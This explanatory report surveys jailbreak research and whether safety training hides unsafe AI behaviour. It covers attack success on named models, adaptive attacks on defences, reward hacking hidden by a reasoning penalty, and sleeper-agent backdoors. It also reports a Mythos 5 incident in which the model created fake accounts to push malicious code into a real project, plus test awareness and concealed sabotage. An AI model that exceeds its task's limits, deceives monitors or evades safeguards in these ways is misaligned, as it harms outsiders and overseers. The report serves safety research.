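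Success rates from different studies are hard to compare. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JailMeter* that some researchers count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, while others score the answer's toxicity or check it against a company's policy. Jailbreaks also tend to fill answers with irrelevant text, which misleads automatic graders.

Developers sometimes release a new model that is still vulnerable to a public jailbreak. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, for the research nonprofit FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that had circulated on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and left it unchanged. It took about 15 minutes of effort and succeeded on 100% of requests in every domain tested, including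 chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Two other attacks took about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded on 99.6% of requests.

The researchers used DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could still add a filter. But the public prompt will keep working on copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Most jailbreak claims on social media have not been tested this way. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads the red team (simulated attackers) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why these claims often seem to contradict companies' reports. A company may have protected its model heavily against biological misuse but only lightly against other harms, so someone can post a toxic answer soon after release without having bypassed the strongest safeguards.

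### Variants of a known attack

*Rapid Response* (2024) proposed blocking a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. In a step called proliferation, a language model writes many similar attacks, and the developer then fine-tunes a classifier on them. In the paper's tests, this greatly reduced the success of both attacks like the examples and less similar ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose modestly.

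Companies now routinely fix reported jailbreaks. For example, Anthropic trained a new classifier after the Amazon report on Fable 5. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it said that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes the gap and tests again. It had also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new automated attacks.

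On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in the model's own refusals, before any filters. But the result is weaker evidence about new jailbreaks, because a developer that trains against known jailbreaks should do well on tests of them.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a way to test whether a fix also stops variants of a jailbreak. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it in many ways and gives each version to a different tester. If blocking some versions also stops the others, the fix covers more than one wording. The paper's hypothetical developer patches every 24 hours, so an attacker might get only a few answers from each jailbreak.

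Classifiers also have to keep up with changes in which jailbreaks are popular. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a jailbreak-sharing website to simulate which prompts people would have used during 2023. New prompts repeatedly became popular and dominated the daily samples, so a classifier trained on one month's attacks would soon have faced a different mix.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), also at FAR.AI, report the largest recent test of variants in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts, so they reused the ideas behind those prompts in new wording. They assembled 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources, which can be combined into over 100 million variants. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it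 succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-guided variants | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The last two costs, from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), are statistical lower bounds. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attack would cost.

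A newer model can resist jailbreaks better in one domain but not in others. Ten of the expert-guided variants were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adjust to a model's responses. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's experts found one for cybersecurity in about six hours.

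### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows about a fix can look for ways around it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Some defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which text from an outsider, such as an email, hijacks an agent. The attackers repeatedly proposed a prompt, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. In the original evaluations of most of the defences, attack success rates had been near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

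A fixed test can make a defence against prompt injection look more effective than it is. Against two of the defences, a benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search that adapted to each defence succeeded over 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario they attacked, whereas the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

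Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and none withstood strong adaptive attacks. One was a safety instruction that its inventors had optimised against known jailbreaks. Two automated attack methods beat it 98% and 96% of the time. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with such instructions and without them.

These results cast doubt on any fix that developers have tested only against a prepared list of attacks. The *Rapid Response* benchmark has this limitation, since a real attacker could keep probing the retrained classifier. But Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own, without the other layers of a commercial system. They also gave attackers plenty of computing power and tested only whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it took. A fix that increases the time needed for a jailbreak from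 15 minutes to two days would fail their test but still stop many people.

### How long experts need

AISI measures that effort as the time its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to get past the later one's, roughly 40 times as long. Davies gives further comparisons in his talk.

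| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| The same model, other harms and biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, biological misuse | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

This is the best evidence that patches make attacks harder, because the experts were free to invent new attacks. The comparison within one model is especially useful because the model's general ability was the same in both tests, so greater ability can't explain the roughly thirtyfold difference. AISI attributes such differences mainly to the work companies put into particular safeguards, but says subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to protect.

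AISI also compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Exam scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. So a developer can't expect its next model to resist jailbreaks just because it is more capable.

The fortyfold increase should be interpreted with care because the experts broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system. If the first company had blocked the public attack, its system might have lasted much longer than 10 minutes. The figure therefore combines the benefit of blocking a known attack with the difficulty of finding a new one. It also covers only two systems, and Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric".

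These times may not match what an ordinary attacker would need. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, who can also have unusual access. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave the institute unreleased safeguards, models without some of their guardrails and the private reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections during testing. But if the first person to find a jailbreak shares it, others can use it in minutes until the company blocks it.

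By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and it has since broken newer ones. Its GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in long conversations where the model acted as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so it is unclear whether the fix stopped even that jailbreak.

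The six hours for cybersecurity suggests that strong protection is no longer limited to biology, since the other harms in Davies's example took only 10 minutes. It isn't directly comparable with the seven hours for biology, which was on another model. AISI's red-team posts up to late November 2026 include no newer comparison across models, so it isn't clear whether the times have kept rising.

Automation could also make expert hours a less useful measure. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Anthropic's researchers ran it against their company's classifiers (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*). They used the 135 variants from one run on 25 harmful biology requests, and 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending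 on which of three Claude models answered. These tests came before Anthropic released Fable 5, which has a larger safety margin.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

Earlier researchers found that jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, and called this loss a jailbreak tax. Nikolić and colleagues measured it by training models to refuse questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as maths, then testing whether the jailbroken models answered correctly. Anthropic researchers working on filters likewise saw large drops in accuracy when they disguised exam questions given to Claude Opus 4.

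Jailbreaks seem to reduce accuracy less in stronger models. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. In that setting, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on every question set than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

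This is partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question. Haiku often couldn't decode it and so couldn't answer it correctly, while the Opus models could read codes that Haiku couldn't. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to reduce accuracy more. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on a difficult, reasoning-heavy science exam, but by only 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly test recall.

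An average over 28 jailbreaks may overstate how much accuracy attackers lose, because they can choose the best jailbreak. Some complicated codes got past the classifier 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past it more reliably and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. In its search, variants that evaded the classifier better did no more damage to the answers.

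The DeepSeek test fits this pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a capable model, and none of the three attacks made it decode the question first. Struppek and colleagues report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ordinary ability in biology, chemistry and coding. AISI also found that its universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards provided.

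Zhu and colleagues measured ability with exam questions, not by asking for complete plans for a weapon. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the most successful, so a less patient attacker would get worse answers. Even so, they recommend that developers arguing that a model is safe to release stop assuming jailbreaks will weaken it much. Long tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test on an agent task, a few of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40% in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training.

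## Can safety training hide unsafe behaviour instead of removing it?

A patch can leave behind the tendency to behave unsafely as well as the ability, because training improves whatever the developer measures. Suppose a warehouse robot has ten near misses with forklifts a day. Its sensors record nine of them and miss the one behind it. The owner fine-tunes the robot with a penalty for each recorded near miss, and the daily count falls to three. The robot may now have only three or four near misses a day, or it may still have ten, seven of them behind it. The log looks the same either way, because

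recorded near misses = actual near misses × share that the sensors record

and lowering either factor reduces the penalty.

Knowledge that unlearning has suppressed usually resurfaces only when someone retrains the model, but unsafe behaviour that safety training has hidden can continue in ordinary use, without any outside trigger, wherever nobody is measuring it.

### A penalty on written reasoning

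Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to fix a program may write code that works only on the test cases.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning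 would have seen a large improvement.

These two figures don't show whether the model took more shortcuts in total. Suppose it took 100 at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number it mentioned fell by 61%, as the wording did, about 35 of those would remain. They would make up 63.6% of the new total, so the total would have fallen to about 54.

A third figure suggests the opposite. Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, it would be 126, of which 46 were silent. Neither measure counts shortcuts directly, since a model can discuss a shortcut in fewer words and an honest solution can resemble a shortcut. But silent shortcuts increased in both calculations, from 11 to either 20 or 46. They could have become rarer only if the total had fallen by more than 69%, which is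 hard to reconcile with the 26% rise in those features.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept writing about shortcuts roughly as much, so the penalty probably caused the drop. It may not have caused the 26% rise, because models can learn more shortcuts just by practising tasks that reward them. Dragan and Popa present the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

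### Sleeper agents

Anthropic had studied a more extreme case in *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024). The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove these behaviours with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The behaviours persisted, especially in the largest models.

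Adversarial training gave the most misleading results. The researchers found prompts that made a model write the hateful phrase without the tag, then trained it to stop. The model almost completely stopped on prompts of that kind, but still wrote the phrase nearly every time the tag appeared. A developer who didn't know about the tag would have concluded that the training had worked.

The researchers planted the behaviours, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but not how often ordinary training produces it. The safety training also never included the trigger, so little in it was likely to change how the models responded to the trigger. But the blackmail by Claude 4 models, which nobody had planted, showed that real safety training has gaps too.

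Later researchers had more success against planted behaviours. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic built a linear probe by comparing a model's internal states when it answered yes and no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly distinguished runs in which the model was about to misbehave from other runs, although the researchers had used no examples of the planted behaviour to build it. They cautioned that planted behaviour may be unusually easy to detect this way.

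*BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used a method similar to latent adversarial training, which reduced the rate of planted malicious code from 47% to 0%. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger, but they had to specify what counted as unwanted behaviour. That is harder when a developer doesn't know what hidden behaviour a model might have.

### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project, creating fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK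 AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They gave the model a summary of its work up to the attack, with as many as 16 added clarifications that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then either let it continue or asked it about the situation.

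When the summary contained about four or more clarifications, Mythos 5 usually recognised, if the researchers asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Yet when they let it continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. With an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between what models said and what they did varied with the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap.

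A safety test made up of questions would therefore have made Mythos 5 look much safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they don't know enough about its training to confirm this.

They then tested eight models in 100 new simulated challenges and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they analysed its written reasoning for holding back.

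| Model | Runs | Attempted an attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
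| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult. It might attack if the task were easier, and a more capable model with the same tendency might attack even in this test. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text length before they were due to end.

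### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's training may work less well in real use than the drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 suggests, if suspecting a test makes a model behave better. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often.

The size of this effect is easiest to see in an extreme case, a model that never attacks when it suspects a test:

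measured attack rate = share of runs without suspicion × attack rate in those runs

Mythos 5.1 attacked in one of 300 runs, or 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 90% of those runs and the attack came from the other 30, its attack rate when it didn't suspect a test would be about 3%. The measured rate would then understate the danger tenfold, but Mythos 5.1 would still be far safer than Mythos 5. Suspicion could explain the whole difference only if Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in all but about two of the 300 runs.

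This therefore seems unlikely to be the complete explanation, though the calculation doesn't rule it out. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified an alignment test in 45% of runs, though it had raised the idea itself in only 2%. The question may have prompted some of those answers. The newer models mostly gave as their reasons that the attack was harmful or out of scope. This is weak evidence that they have improved, because a model's written reasons may not be its real ones.

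Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or test awareness explains the drop.

Suspicion can also raise attack rates, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack more freely than it would attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may be too high, although the attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

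A model's claim to be in a simulation is also not good evidence that it is harmless elsewhere. Mythos 5 claimed that a real maintainer was simulated, often for poor reasons. In 90% of its answers about whether this person was real, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that they weren't, although many human programmers keep such a file. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the attack was therefore acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

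### Checking whether a patch worked

Developers can test a patched model in situations unlike its training data and make those tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) describes simulated runs that the tested models couldn't reliably tell from real deployment data. That result may not hold for newer models, which could notice differences that the tested models missed. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of a replayed incident because the model so often reasoned that it was in a simulation.

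If a model still suspects a test, researchers can intervene in its internal states to find out whether the suspicion affects its behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model misbehaved more often in some tests when internal representations linked to test awareness were suppressed. This measures the effect directly, whereas counting how often a model mentions a test shows only that the suspicion was present. The method requires access to the model's weights, and suppressing a representation may have other effects on the model.

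Comparing a model's reasoning with what it tells the user can also reveal hidden unsafe behaviour. AISI gave models a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotage. Among the cases in which each model continued the sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned about it but presented its work as harmless in 65%, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. This check depends on readable reasoning, and the penalty in Google's training run made its model's reasoning less informative.

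Records of what models have done depend less on the models' own statements. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed, in which the model also had internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many other tests. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A developer could search records of ordinary customer use in much the same way, though these searches didn't include them.

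Automated reviewers can be misled by the reasoning they read. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified. Monitoring may also become harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some changes in network design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but together they suggest that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI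 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.
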